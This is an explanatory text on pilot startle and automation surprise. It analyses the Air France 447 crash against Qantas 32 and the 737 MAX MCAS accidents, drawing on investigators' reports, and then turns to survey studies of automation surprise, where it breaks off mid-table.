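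Losing reliable airspeed readings also changed how the aircraft responded to its pilots. On an A330, the pilot's stick sends signals to computers, which move the control surfaces according to rules called a control law. Under normal law, the computers keep the wing below the angle at which it stalls, even if the pilot holds the stick all the way back. When the airspeed readings become unreliable, the computers switch to alternate law, which removes this protection and leaves only a stall warning. On flight 447, the switch also gave the pilots more direct control over the tilt of the wings than they were used to.

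An airliner at cruising height is always fairly close to a stall. Its angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, is normally only about 1.5 degrees below the angle that triggers the stall warning. The A330 did not display the angle of attack, so pilots had to judge their margin from the speed.

Icing was therefore a common cause of losing the autopilot, the stall protection and the speed readings that the pilots needed to fly without the other two. The same weather had also been occupying the pilots for some time.

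### The crew before the failure

The pilot flying was a 32-year-old copilot with 2,936 flying hours, 807 of them on this type of aircraft. The route crossed a belt of storms near the equator, and he repeatedly suggested climbing above the cloud, but the air was too warm for the aircraft to climb as high as he wanted. The BEA detected some anxiety in his insistence. The captain, who had almost 11,000 hours, seemed unworried and did not answer clearly.

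At 02:02 the captain left for his rest without giving instructions for the storms. Most of the airline's captains rested at this stage of the flight. A second copilot, aged 37 and with 6,547 hours, had taken the captain's seat and now monitored the flight. The captain had implicitly left the other, less experienced copilot in charge, but the second copilot gradually took the lead.

At 02:06 the pilot flying warned the cabin crew to expect turbulence. Two minutes later the monitoring pilot increased the sensitivity of the weather radar and suggested going left. They turned 12 degrees, slowed slightly and switched on the engine de-icing. The cockpit smelled of ozone, which the pilot flying did not seem to recognise, and ice crystals were hitting the aircraft noisily.

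The BEA thinks avoiding the turbulence and planning a climb had already taken up some of the pilots' mental capacity. It also points out that concentration tends to be lower in cruise, when little changes. So the crew were preoccupied with the weather but had nothing to do at the controls. The turbulence stayed light, and neither pilot was close to overload. Nobody had mentioned that ice crystals could cause the loss of speed readings, although Air France had told its pilots about earlier incidents.

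### From disconnection to impact

| Time | Seconds since disconnection | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 02:10:05 | 0 | The autopilot disconnects with a loud alarm. The pilot flying takes the controls and soon pulls the nose up. |
| 02:10:10 | 5 | The stall warning sounds for about a second, then again briefly three seconds later. |
| 02:10:16 | 11 | The monitoring pilot says "we've lost the speeds". |
| 02:10:36 | 31 | The left speed display recovers and shows 223 knots, about 50 knots less than before the climb. |
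| 02:10:51 | 46 | The stall warning starts again and continues for 54 seconds. The pilot flying applies full power and pulls the nose up. |
| About 02:11:06 | 61 | All three speed displays agree, at 185 knots. The aircraft peaks at about 38,000 feet. |
| 02:11:42 | 97 | The captain returns. The aircraft is soon falling through 35,000 feet at about 10,000 feet per minute. |
| 02:14:28 | 263 | The aircraft hits the sea. |

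A gust struck just as the autopilot disconnected, and the aircraft rolled 8 degrees to the right in two seconds. The pilot flying moved the stick almost from one side to the other to level the wings, which kept the aircraft rocking. He also raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute and lost speed.

The monitoring pilot noticed the climb and several times told the pilot flying to descend. The pilot flying agreed and lowered the nose, but not enough to stop climbing. Two seconds before the long stall warning, he had the roll under control, with the nose at just over 6 degrees and the angle of attack at slightly under 5 degrees. The aircraft was slow and still climbing, and lowering the nose would have saved it, but he raised the nose.

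The pilots noticed the failure immediately and identified the loss of speed readings within 11 seconds. The time budget ran out later, while they were trying to work out what else was wrong and the aircraft was losing speed. BEA judged that it was "doubtless already too late" when the captain came back, although it also wrote that a very determined crew who understood the stall might still have recovered. If it was already too late when he returned, the time budget was less than 97 seconds.

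The pilots' own actions caused most of that limit. The investigators simulated the first 49 seconds after the disconnection, using the recorded control movements and adding gusts until the simulation matched the flight. They found that without input from the pilot flying, the aircraft would have rolled gradually to the left, with very little change in pitch or altitude.

The pilots could not have left the controls alone indefinitely, because someone had to keep the wings level and the engines were producing slightly too little power for level flight. But the icing made the left airspeed display wrong for only 29 seconds, the standby display for 54 and the right display for at most 61. If the ice had cleared as quickly at the original height, a pilot who kept the wings level and the nose where it was, and restored some power, would have had all three airspeed readings back in about a minute.

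### Alarms, messages and misleading cues

The climb set off an alert for leaving the selected altitude. It sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the disconnection and the long stall warning, 31 of them without a break. Four seconds before that warning, one of the pilots pressed a lit amber button that cancels cautions. The unlit button next to it would have silenced the altitude alert. BEA could not tell whether the pilot was trying to stop the noise or pressed the button because it was lit.

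The stall warning, by contrast, sounded for only about two seconds in the same period, although a stall was the most serious danger. It should have sounded for longer, but the angle of attack that triggers it depends on the measured speed. When ice made all three speeds read far too low, the computers raised the threshold to about 10 degrees and the warning stopped.

A screen in the centre of the cockpit lists faults and, for many of them, what to do. On flight 447 it showed the consequences of the failure in rapid succession, including the loss of the autopilot, the autothrust and the normal control law. Several computers had detected that the speed measurements disagreed, but the pilots received no message about it. One message gave a maximum speed without a minimum, which could have led the pilots to think that the main risk was flying too fast.

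The pilots had practised for unreliable speed readings a few months earlier, but at low altitude and with no fault messages. In that exercise, they had to spot that the speed did not fit the aircraft's pitch and power. On the real flight, they noticed the wrong speeds but also had to explain a screen full of other apparent failures. The BEA suspects they thought the problem was much more complex than it was.

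The crew's attempt to diagnose the fault also made things worse. The monitoring pilot switched the right-hand display to another source of speed data, probably to give the pilot flying a good reading. The original source was about to recover but the new one was still wrong, so the switch prolonged the false reading.

The most misleading cue may have been the flight director, a pair of green bars on each pilot's main display that show where to steer. The bars disappear when the computers cannot find two valid speeds and reappear automatically when they can, whereas the autopilot and autothrust stay off until a pilot presses a button. During the climb, the bars came back in a mode set to climb at 6,000 feet per minute, and later at 1,400. They were visible from four seconds before the long stall warning until almost the end of it, still set for a climb.

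The BEA thinks the flight director bars probably influenced the pilot flying, because he kept the nose close to the position they indicated. But no recorder shows where he was looking, and the investigators acknowledge that they cannot be sure he followed them. The procedure for unreliable airspeed includes switching off the flight director.

Neither copilot mentioned the stall warning. They may not have heard it over the altitude alert, or they may have thought it was false. The pilot flying may also have believed that the aircraft could not stall, which would have been true under normal law.

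His actions suggest that he was torn between two frames, stall and overspeed. He applied full power, which was part of the stall procedure at the time. But 51 seconds after the long warning began, he said "I have the impression we have speed", reduced the power to idle and then tried to extend the speed brakes. The aircraft's shaking could have supported either frame, because pilots learned in their theoretical training to associate it with both very low and very high speeds, although on the A330 it occurs only near a stall.

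After the captain returned, the stall warning became confusing. The computers treat angle-of-attack readings as invalid when the measured speeds are all below 60 knots, so the warning stopped even though the aircraft was deep in a stall. When the pilot flying lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. On at least two occasions he then pulled the nose up, and it stopped. A pilot guided by the warning would have wrongly concluded that lowering the nose caused the stall and raising it ended the stall.

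### What BEA attributes to startle

In the report's main analysis, BEA limits its claim about startle to the excessive size of the first nose-up inputs, which it says "can be explained by the startle effect and the emotional shock" of the disconnection. BEA adds that a lack of practice at high altitude and an unfamiliar control law made the reaction worse.

Even without startle, the pilot flying had reason to raise the nose rather than lower it. The nose had dropped by 2 degrees just before the disconnection, and his display may have shown a loss of about 300 feet and a slight descent. Raising the nose a little would have been a sensible response to those readings, but he raised it far too much.

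BEA finds it much harder to explain why he kept the nose up, and offers several possibilities:

- The pilots may have been concentrating on the roll, the speeds or the fault messages.
- The pilot flying may have begun the climb he had wanted earlier, perhaps without fully intending to.
- He may have been drawn to the clear sky above the cloud.
- Trying to understand the situation may have left him too little mental capacity for flying.
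- The turbulence may have disguised how the aircraft was responding.

The investigators also tested simpler explanations for the stick inputs of the pilot flying. His seat position suited his build, so an awkward reach probably did not cause them. During checks on the ground in Rio, he had moved the stick sideways without also pulling it back.

Workload could explain the first and fourth possibilities, and the second involves a plan he had made before anything went wrong. Surprise and stress might have strengthened any of these. The recordings don't show which explanation is correct, and more than one could be.

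The report's wording makes startle harder to separate from surprise. It attributes the excessive sideways inputs to "surprise" and the excessive nose-up inputs to "the startle effect", although the same person made both in the same few seconds. The pilots' words and actions are good evidence of surprise because they show that the crew did not understand what was happening. Startle is plausible because the alarm was loud and sudden, but nobody measured the pilots' heart rates or filmed their reactions.

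In its recommendations, the BEA makes the larger claim that startle played a "major role" both in destabilising the aircraft and in the two pilots' understanding of the situation. It also lists poor management of startle among the causes. But the detailed analysis supports the larger claim much less well than the limited one.

The limited claim also fits the laboratory findings better. The first large pull came well within the period when startle disturbed steering in those experiments, but the pull that began the final stall came after 46 seconds. The danger was real and growing, so a stress response could have lasted that long. But by then the pilot flying was also confused, busy and surrounded by alarms, and no recording can separate the effects of these.

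At a training conference in December 2008, six months before the crash, Airbus told airlines that crews needed to contain the "startle factor" and make measured control inputs. It also discussed frozen pitot probes as a possible cause of a stall. Because this concern predates the investigation, startle is a more credible explanation in general, but the conference is not evidence about what happened to this pilot.

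### Other crews with the same failure

The BEA studied 13 earlier cases in which A330s or the closely related A340s lost reliable speed readings in cruise. Four were Air France flights, and the other nine came from four other airlines. All the crews were flying in cloud and turbulence when the autopilot disconnected by itself.

The investigators found no sign that any of these crews had applied the procedure for unreliable speeds. Its first steps are to switch off the autopilot, flight director and autothrust, and set a fixed pitch and power that are safe without a speed reading. Yet all 13 aircraft stayed within their flight envelope, the range of conditions in which they can fly normally. Most crews held the nose where it was or descended.

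The investigators also looked at a rougher flight in November 2003 by another A330, operated by the Brazilian airline TAM. At least two of its probes iced up at 36,000 feet. Both pilots pulled back on their sticks, one of them all the way, and the nose rose by 8 degrees. This set off the stall warning several times, and each time the crew pushed the nose down hard. People on board would at times have felt almost twice their normal weight, and at other times floated upwards.

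| | 13 comparison events | TAM, 2003 | Flight 447 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | Disconnected every time | Disconnected | Disconnected |
| Duration | Speeds wrong for up to 3 minutes 20 seconds without a break | Whole episode lasted 4 minutes | Icing affected each speed display for 61 seconds at most |
| Stall warning | Sounded in nine cases | Sounded several times | Sounded briefly, then for 54 seconds |
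| Response to the warning | Five crews descended deliberately | Strong nose-down inputs | Full power and nose-up inputs |
| Change in altitude | About 1,000 feet, apart from the deliberate descents | Less than 600 feet | Climbed 3,000 feet, then fell into the sea |

Flight 447 differed from the other flights in its long climb and in the crew's nose-up inputs during the stall warning. The failure itself was not unusually long, and other crews also overlooked the procedure.

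BEA also compared accounts from crews in 17 similar events, two of which were among the 13. These crews found the situation hard to analyse and rarely used the procedure. Some couldn't decide which procedure to use because there were so many warnings. Others were sure the speeds were wrong, so they decided that a procedure for "unreliable" speeds did not apply. Many noticed the stall warning but thought it made no sense.

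Their disbelief was understandable. In eight of the nine comparison cases where the stall warning sounded, no distinct control input had caused it. Once an aircraft has lost its normal protections, turbulence at cruising speed can briefly push the angle of attack past the warning threshold. A crew could safely treat such a warning as false if they kept the pitch and power steady. The first short warnings on flight 447 resembled these, except that the pilot flying had pulled the nose up sharply, and the monitoring pilot may not have known it.

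Before the accident, Airbus, Air France and the authorities knew that pitot probes could ice up, and they worked on better probes. They considered the remaining risk acceptable because a procedure existed and no aircraft had strayed far from its flight path. BEA found that this assessment had kept them from recognising that crews repeatedly failed to use the procedure.

### How far the evidence can establish startle as a cause

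The comparison shows that losing the autopilot and the airspeed readings at the same time does not normally lead to a crash, but it does not show how often it does so. BEA chose the 13 cases because it had the crews' reports and the recorded data, so a flight whose crew died could not have been included. It left out the TAM flight for lack of a crew report, although that aircraft was flown much more like flight 447. Even if the 13 safe flights had been chosen at random, they would be compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a crash rate as high as about one in five.

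The 13 cases were not matched to flight 447 on the pilots' experience, their workload beforehand or whether the captain was in the cockpit. Any of these could have contributed to the difference.

The comparison is even less informative about startle, because nobody measured it in any of these crews. Startle alone cannot explain the crash if the other pilots were just as startled, but it might explain a good deal if they were less startled. BEA describes the TAM flight as another illustration of startle, but without a report from the crew, the main evidence for this is the large control movements that startle is supposed to explain.

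Hindsight also makes it harder to judge the crew fairly. The pilot flying's remarks about the cloud would have been ordinary conversation on an uneventful flight, but they sound ominous to someone who knows how this one ended. Most of the captain's colleagues also chose to rest before storms, though his decision looks careless without that context.

The investigators tried to guard against this by asking whether a different crew would probably have reacted in the same way. They had good grounds for saying yes about some reactions. Any crew would have been surprised by the disconnection, and other crews had also dismissed brief stall warnings and failed to apply the procedure. These reactions point to weaknesses in the training and the cockpit design, whatever these two pilots' state of mind. But nothing like the long climb happened in the 13 comparison cases, and it is also the part that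 startle explains least well.

A strong case for startle as a cause requires evidence that the pilot was startled, that he would otherwise have pulled up less, and that a smaller pull would have prevented the crash. The first is likely, the second is reasonable, and the third is uncertain because the aircraft could still have recovered 44 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, when the first pull was over. A smaller pull would have left the pilots with more speed and fewer alarms, but they might still have misunderstood the stall warning.

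### The criminal appeal

The BEA investigates accidents to improve safety and does not assign blame. The French courts had to decide whether Air France and Airbus were guilty of involuntary manslaughter. In April 2023 a lower court acquitted both companies. The court found errors of "imprudence" but no indisputable causal link with the accident, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026).

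The Paris appeal court reversed that decision on 21 May 2026. It held the companies "solely and entirely responsible" and fined each the maximum of €225,000, as AFP reported in *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026). According to Airways Magazine's *air france airbus found guilty in af447 crash*, the court considered that the companies could have prevented the crash by dealing sooner with known risks, including pitot icing and inadequate pilot training.

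Air France had started to replace the type of probe fitted to flight 447. According to the BEA, the airline modified the first aircraft on 30 May 2009, the day before the flight left Rio. The European regulator had reviewed earlier icing incidents and decided not to make the change compulsory.

The verdict does not settle how much startle contributed, because a company can be responsible for failing to prepare its pilots whether they were startled, confused or overloaded. The court's use of "solely" also does not mean that the pilots' actions had no effect on the aircraft, since legal responsibility is separate from physical cause. Al Jazeera's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty of manslaughter in 2009 crash* (2026) reports that Airbus planned to appeal, so the conviction may not be final.

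## Qantas 32 and the Boeing 737 MAX accidents

Qantas flight 32 suffered far more damage in flight than Air France 447, but nobody on board was reported hurt. The Airbus A380 left Singapore for Sydney on 4 November 2010 with 469 people. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight uncontained engine failure overhead Batam Island, Indonesia* (2013), covers the crew's actions from the engine failure to the landing 1 hour and 45 minutes later.

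### A burst engine and a working autopilot

About four minutes after take-off, as the aircraft climbed through 7,000 feet, the pilots heard two loud bangs almost together. An oil fire in one of the four engines had separated a turbine disc from its shaft, and the disc sped up until it burst. A large fragment went through the left wing and a fuel tank. Debris damaged about 650 wires, causing many systems to fail at once. The aircraft lost one of its hydraulic systems, the generators on two engines, some of its brakes, and the slats that give the wing extra lift at low speed.

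The captain immediately pressed the buttons that hold altitude and heading. He expected the autothrust to reduce power as the aircraft levelled off, but it had stopped working, so he pulled the thrust levers back himself. He could correct this automation surprise with a single familiar movement, and the autopilot still worked.

The first message on the fault screen was about an overheating turbine. The captain confirmed that he was flying and told the first officer to start the procedures on the screen. The crew had to set the engine to idle and wait 30 seconds. During the wait a fire warning appeared for a second or two, then the overheat message came back and the 30 seconds started again. They shut the engine down and twice tried to discharge each of its two fire extinguishers, but never got confirmation that either had worked.

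The burst engine was a common cause, like the ice on flight 447, because it both disabled some of the automation and gave the crew a lot of extra work. But the autopilot held the aircraft steady while the crew did this work.

### Fifty minutes of procedures

The pilots considered returning at once, climbing or holding. They chose to hold because they could control the aircraft and had plenty of fuel, and they kept reviewing that decision. They told air traffic control they needed about 30 minutes to deal with the messages, but it took them about 50. Meanwhile the aircraft flew an oval pattern at 7,400 feet, close to the airport.

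The second officer went into the cabin to look at the wing and saw a trail of leaking fuel about half a metre wide. The crew had started a fuel transfer early on, as part of the engine failure procedure. When further fuel messages appeared, they decided not to transfer any more fuel because they did not know whether the fuel system was intact.

The crew then had trouble calculating whether the runway was long enough. The extra pilots entered nine failed systems and the maximum landing weight into a laptop program, which gave no result because the required landing distance exceeded the runway length. They tried again with the actual weight, 41 tonnes higher, and the program calculated that the aircraft could stop with 100 metres to spare.

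The program could calculate a shorter landing distance for a heavier aircraft because of how it applied an allowance for ordinary pilots not landing perfectly. It multiplied the distance by a factor for each failed system. At or below the maximum landing weight, it applied the allowance to every failure, but above that weight it applied it only once. If the allowance were 5 per cent (an invented figure), applying it nine times would add 55 per cent to the distance.

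The captain tested the controls by hand before leaving the holding pattern and again as the crew prepared the aircraft for landing. The autopilot disconnected twice during the approach, and he flew by hand after the second disconnection, at about 800 feet. He added power when two low-energy alerts sounded. The aircraft stopped about 150 metres from the end of the 4,000-metre runway. Airbus later calculated that full braking would have left 1,700 metres, a much larger margin than the crew could have known about.

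Even the Qantas 32 pilots missed calls from cabin staff trying to report the damage. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the pilots had cancelled the horn for these calls without recognising it among the other warnings.

The cabin manager, Michael von Reth, also became overloaded. He recalled being "in overdrive" for perhaps half an hour as people and alarms competed for his attention. He then put a colleague in charge of the upper deck and concentrated on a few signals, such as calls from the cockpit and the sound of the engines. He told the passengers that the pilots were jettisoning fuel, as they normally would before an early landing, but the damage had made this impossible. This error in his frame did no harm because no decision depended on it.

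### What made the difference

Time probably mattered most. The crew of flight 447 probably had less than 97 seconds, while the Qantas crew had at least an hour and three quarters, which let them spend 50 minutes on procedures, send someone to look at the wing and redo a calculation.

They had that time because the aircraft remained controllable. In April 2011 Airbus reproduced the damaged aircraft in a simulator, with one of the Qantas pilots taking part. The simulator crew could control it with every fuel imbalance they tried and rated the effect on handling as minor. This also suggests that refusing to transfer more fuel carried little risk.

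The autopilot did much of the flying while the crew worked through the messages. The weather was clear, and nothing unusual had occupied the pilots before the bangs.

The flight also had five pilots in the cockpit instead of the usual three, because one captain was training to assess other pilots and another was supervising him. Together they had more than 72,000 flying hours, but the captain in command had only 570 on the A380, fewer than the 807 that the pilot flying on Air France 447 had on his type. The captain in command flew and the first officer handled the fault messages, while the others inspected the damage, spoke to the passengers and worked on the landing distance.

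The ATSB judged that the normal crew would probably have responded similarly without the extra pilots, though the crew might have stayed in the air longer or dropped tasks not essential to safety. The ATSB thought these differences were unlikely to have made the flight less safe, because the pilots' training and Airbus's procedures required them to complete certain tasks before landing.

The judgement is reasonable for this flight, because more time could partly make up for fewer people. A smaller crew could have done the same jobs one after another, which would not be possible with only 40 seconds. But the ATSB was reasoning about what would have happened, and nobody has tested two or three pilots with the same failures. A smaller crew might have made more mistakes as well as working more slowly.

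One successful flight cannot show which advantage was decisive, because the crew had all of them at once. Knowing the outcome also affects how people judge the crew's decisions. The decision not to transfer fuel seems wise because the flight landed safely, but if the imbalance had made the aircraft uncontrollable, investigators would probably have reported it as a failure to follow procedure.

The Qantas flight also provides little evidence about startle. The bangs could have startled all five pilots, but nobody measured their reactions. The captain's first response was simple and well practised, so he may have been badly startled and still carried it out.

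### How one sensor misled the automation and the pilots

In the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, the automation kept working but acted on false information. The aircraft had larger engines than earlier 737s, and tests during its design showed that they tended to push the nose up when the wing was already at a steep angle to the air. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this.

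MCAS moved the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. Pilots also move it, with switches on the control wheel, to "trim" the aircraft so that they don't have to keep pushing or pulling the control column. If the stabiliser is set too far nose-down, they have to pull continuously to stay level.

*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board, explains how the original version of MCAS worked. When a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted and either of two sensors showed too high an angle of attack, MCAS trimmed the nose down. If the angle then fell, it moved the stabiliser back. Pilots could interrupt it with their trim switches, but if the reading was still high five seconds after they released the switches, it trimmed the nose down again.

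MCAS stops when lowering the nose reduces the sensor's reading, but if the sensor is stuck at a high reading, MCAS can repeat the movement indefinitely. Pilots could end the cycle by using two cutout switches to disconnect the motor that moves the stabiliser.

The same false reading set off a stall warning that shook the captain's control column. It also corrupted the captain's airspeed and altitude readings, which triggered alerts that they disagreed with the first officer's. None of these alerts identified MCAS. The stall warning was especially misleading because pilots normally respond to one by lowering the nose, but the danger was that MCAS was lowering it too far.

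The failed sensor was therefore a common cause. It made the automation malfunction and gave the pilots several false or secondary problems to investigate, with no contribution from the weather.

### Three crews and the same fault

The first of the three crews, on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta in October 2018, landed safely. The left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right, and the control column shook throughout the flight. The pilots countered several nose-down movements before they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain used the cutout switches, then turned the system back on. The problem returned almost immediately, which gave him good evidence about which system to leave off, and he cut it out again. The crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

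The captain reported the speed and altitude messages to an engineer, but he did not mention the shaking column or his use of the cutout switches, the information that would have helped the next crew most.

That crew took the same aircraft out of Jakarta the following morning, 29 October, as Lion Air flight 610. The control column began shaking at take-off. The first officer asked air traffic control for the aircraft's altitude and later its speed, which suggests that the crew were trying to work out which instruments to trust. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS trimmed the nose down for ten seconds. The crew trimmed it back up, and MCAS trimmed it down again.

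The movements stopped while the crew had the flaps extended for almost two minutes. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS moved the stabiliser more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each movement, but did not fully counter the last few, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea. All 189 people on board died.

Responding sensibly to each movement kept these pilots flying for about eight minutes after the first one, but they did not find the explanation that would have led them to the cutout switches. A person without a fitting frame can therefore act correctly for some time, but may have to keep repeating the action until they fail at it.

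Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. Shortly after it left Addis Ababa, the reading from the left angle-of-attack sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59 degrees higher than the right one. BEA's *Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines* attributes this to an object, most likely a bird, hitting the sensor. BEA, the French investigation agency, helped with the Ethiopian inquiry but disagreed with parts of its report.

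The Ethiopian Airlines crew should have had better information. After the Lion Air accident, the FAA ordered an addition to the flight manual with a description of the fault and an instruction to leave the cutout switches off for the rest of the flight. Ethiopian Airlines sent this out electronically, but the BEA found that the airline had no way to ensure that pilots had read and understood it.

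The pilots did use the cutout switches, about half a minute after the first MCAS movement. By then the stabiliser was well towards nose-down, the captain was pulling with a force of 80 pounds, and the engines were still at take-off power. As the aircraft went faster, the forces on the control column and manual trim wheel became unmanageable. About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder showed the electric trim working again, which means the switches were back on. Five seconds after two brief nose-up inputs, MCAS moved the stabiliser again and the aircraft dived.

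On this flight, the pilots found the right switches but had not restored the trim or reduced power. Pilots who take over must do more than understand the fault, and they may understand it too late if the aircraft's condition has worsened by then.

### How much the Ethiopian crew contributed

The BEA agrees with Ethiopia's investigators that MCAS contributed to the accident. But it objects that they considered only MCAS as a cause and did not properly analyse the crew's actions, particularly in the minute or so before MCAS first activated. The NTSB made similar objections. When the Ethiopian report left out the NTSB's comments, the agency took the unusual step of publishing them itself (NTSB, 2022).

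According to the BEA, the pilots should have responded to the shaking column with the stall procedure, which begins with leaving the autopilot off and disconnecting the autothrottle. Instead, the captain tried three times to engage the autopilot. It engaged on the third attempt and lowered the nose to reach a false minimum speed, then disconnected after 33 seconds. The BEA thinks his first attempt, below the height allowed by the airline, "may be symptomatic of a state of stress". The first officer had only about 300 flying hours, and his lack of initiative on the voice recording suggests the events overwhelmed him.

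Stress is a plausible explanation for the Ethiopian captain's first attempt to engage the autopilot, but he may also have wanted it to free him to think. The Qantas captain used his autopilot this way, with good results. His could still hold the aircraft steady, while the Ethiopian one was following a false speed target. Pilots cannot know whether automation will help unless they know which information it depends on.

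The case against the design still stands despite the BEA's criticisms. The crew made mistakes before MCAS moved the stabiliser, but the aircraft was still flying when a single broken sensor triggered repeated nose-down movements. The crash may have required both the crew's mistakes and the design.

### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Before an airliner enters service, its manufacturer must assess how dangerous each possible malfunction would be, and more serious hazards require stronger protection. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS movement in normal flight as "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". The rating depended on four assumptions about pilots, which the NTSB compared with what happened in the accidents.

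| Boeing's assumption | What happened on the three flights |
|---|---|
| Pilots readily recognise the unwanted movement and can counter it with the normal controls, without a special procedure | All three crews countered the first movement at least partly, but it kept coming back |
| Countering it takes no exceptional skill or strength | The Ethiopian captain pulled with a force of more than 90 pounds after the first movement |
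| Pilots immediately trim away heavy control forces, or change the aircraft's configuration or flight conditions | The Ethiopian captain's first trim input was too short to remove the force |
| Pilots follow the emergency procedure they have memorised | One Lion Air crew used the cutout switches after several movements and the other did not; the Ethiopian crew used them with the aircraft still out of trim |

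Boeing used the same assumptions for MCAS as for all its aircraft, and they were consistent with FAA rules and guidance. Under the guidance, manufacturers were to assume that pilots would take "immediate action" to reduce heavy forces, and so did not have to consider such forces lasting for any significant time.

Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, so the pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavier and saw the nose drop. But it did not simulate the broken sensor that could trigger that movement, so the column did not shake and no messages about speed or altitude appeared. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts could affect pilots.

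The tests therefore gave the wrong success rate for judging the risk, because they measured how pilots handled a moving stabiliser without the other effects of a failed sensor.

The NTSB's finding about the tests is solid, since Boeing itself described what it had simulated. It is less certain how much the extra alerts delayed the crews. The BEA thinks the Ethiopian pilots probably never saw the speed and altitude messages, because they didn't mention them. If so, the messages didn't distract them, although the shaking column may have. The Ethiopian crew also found the cutout switches quickly, so slow recognition explains their crash less well than the Lion Air one.

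Experiments also give reason to doubt that pilots respond immediately. Gardini, Chiavelli and colleagues (2022) report in *Conceptual Models of Startle, Surprise and Automation Bias* that pilots in an experiment by Casner and colleagues took between 1.9 and 18.2 seconds to respond to an unexpected low-altitude stall. They also describe a study in which Scarpari and colleagues (2021) simulated emergencies, including engine failures, for eleven experienced helicopter pilots. Only two had average reaction times that met the certification standard. Helicopter standards do not apply to the 737, but the result shows that a required response time can be too short for most of the pilots it applies to.

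### Changes to the aircraft and the rules

Boeing (2019) changed MCAS so that it activates only if both sensors agree. Boeing also limited MCAS to one activation in response to a false reading, and to a movement that pilots can overcome with the control column. These changes make a quick diagnosis less critical, because a pilot who never works out what has happened can still fly the aircraft.

The NTSB asked the FAA to require Boeing and other American manufacturers to consider every alert that could accompany a failure when they assume that pilots will respond correctly. It also recommended better methods for testing such assumptions, and standards for systems that show pilots which action is most urgent. A 2002 joint study by the FAA and industry had already found no way to estimate the probability of human error with a particular design.

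Indonesia's investigators also blamed the assumptions. They told the victims' families that the assumptions followed industry guidelines but "turned out to be incorrect" (*Boeing jet design flaw led to Lion Air JT610 crash*, The Jakarta Post, 2019). They added that the lack of guidance about MCAS in manuals and training had made it harder for crews to respond.

In December 2020 the US Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which directed the FAA to require "realistic pilot response times" when manufacturers assess significant design changes to existing airliners. This improves on assuming that pilots act immediately, but a response time is only realistic if the test includes the confusion that the failure would cause.

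### Comparison with Air France 447

The time budgets in the table depend partly on what the pilots did. For the two 737 MAX flights, the budgets start when MCAS first moved the stabilizer, although the false stall warning had begun earlier.

| | Air France 447 | Qantas 32 | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian 302 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Disconnection alarm, fault messages, intermittent stall warning | Two bangs and a flood of fault messages | False stall warning, speed and altitude messages | False stall warning, speed and altitude messages, general caution |
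| Time budget | Probably less than 97 seconds | At least 1 hour 45 minutes | About 8 minutes | Less than 4 minutes |
| Automation left | No autopilot or autothrust; flight director came and went | Autopilot, but no autothrust | MCAS, using false data | MCAS, using false data; autopilot for 33 seconds before that |
| Prior workload | Planning around storms, with little to do at the controls | Normal climb in clear weather | Take-off, then false alerts before MCAS moved | Take-off, then false alerts before MCAS moved |
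| Outcome | All 228 people died | All 469 people survived | All 189 people died | All 157 people died |

The time budget best distinguishes the flight that landed from those that crashed, whereas the number of warnings does not distinguish them, since the Qantas crew had a great many. The crews' own actions partly determined how much time they had. The Qantas captain levelled off and reduced power before anyone knew what had happened, which kept the aircraft steady while the crew investigated. On Air France 447 the pilot flying climbed and lost speed, and on Ethiopian 302 the engines stayed at take-off power while the control forces grew. The Lion Air crew gained several minutes by repeatedly trimming the nose up, but they had to keep counteracting the automation while trying to understand it.

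## What pilots report from service, and methods for recovering from startle

Accident reports cannot show how often automation surprises pilots on ordinary flights, because investigators examine a surprise in detail only after something has gone badly wrong. *Automation surprise* (de Boer and Hurts, 2017) surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots to estimate how often it happens. *Models of Automation Surprise* (de Boer and Dekker, 2017) used answers from the same questionnaire to compare two explanations of why it happens.

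### Automation surprise on ordinary flights

The questionnaire asked pilots about the last time they had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?" One pilot described programming a new approach into the flight computer while already flying one, which can make the aircraft turn back to the starting point. The pilot understood the reason but was still surprised for a fraction of a second.

Pilots experienced an automation surprise about three times a year on average. The typical pilot in the sample made 28 flights a month, so that is about one surprise every 110 flights. Fewer than 10 per cent of the surprises put the aircraft into an undesired state, such as the wrong speed or height, and only one damaged the aircraft. De Boer and Hurts estimated that a pilot has a surprise serious enough to report once every one to three years.

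Many automation surprises do not require a takeover. Trippe and Mauro (2015), in *Understanding Automation Surprise*, describe three kinds from American incident reports: the automation gives an alert, moves the controls in a way the pilots did not expect, or disconnects. Only a disconnection always leaves the pilots to fly by hand, so three surprises a year may involve fewer than three takeovers.

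### Two explanations of automation surprise

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) treat automation surprise as the result of a lapse by pilots. When automation works reliably for a long time, pilots come to trust it too much, check it less often and lose track of what it is doing, so they are surprised when it does something they should have expected.

Rankin, Woltjer and Field (2016) regard surprise as a normal part of making sense of a complex system. Pilots interpret what the automation does using incomplete knowledge of it, so even an attentive pilot will sometimes expect the wrong thing.

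If lapses cause most surprises, airlines should train pilots to resist complacency. If complexity causes most of them, designers should make the automation easier to understand, and pilots need practice with ambiguous situations.

De Boer and Dekker drew three contrasting predictions from the explanations and compared them with the pilots' answers about their most recent surprise.

| Question | Prediction if surprise is a lapse | Prediction if surprise is normal sensemaking | Pilots' answers |
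|---|---|---|---|
| Did you trust the automation less afterwards? | Yes, perhaps much less after a single event | Not necessarily | 59% no change; 9% a large drop |
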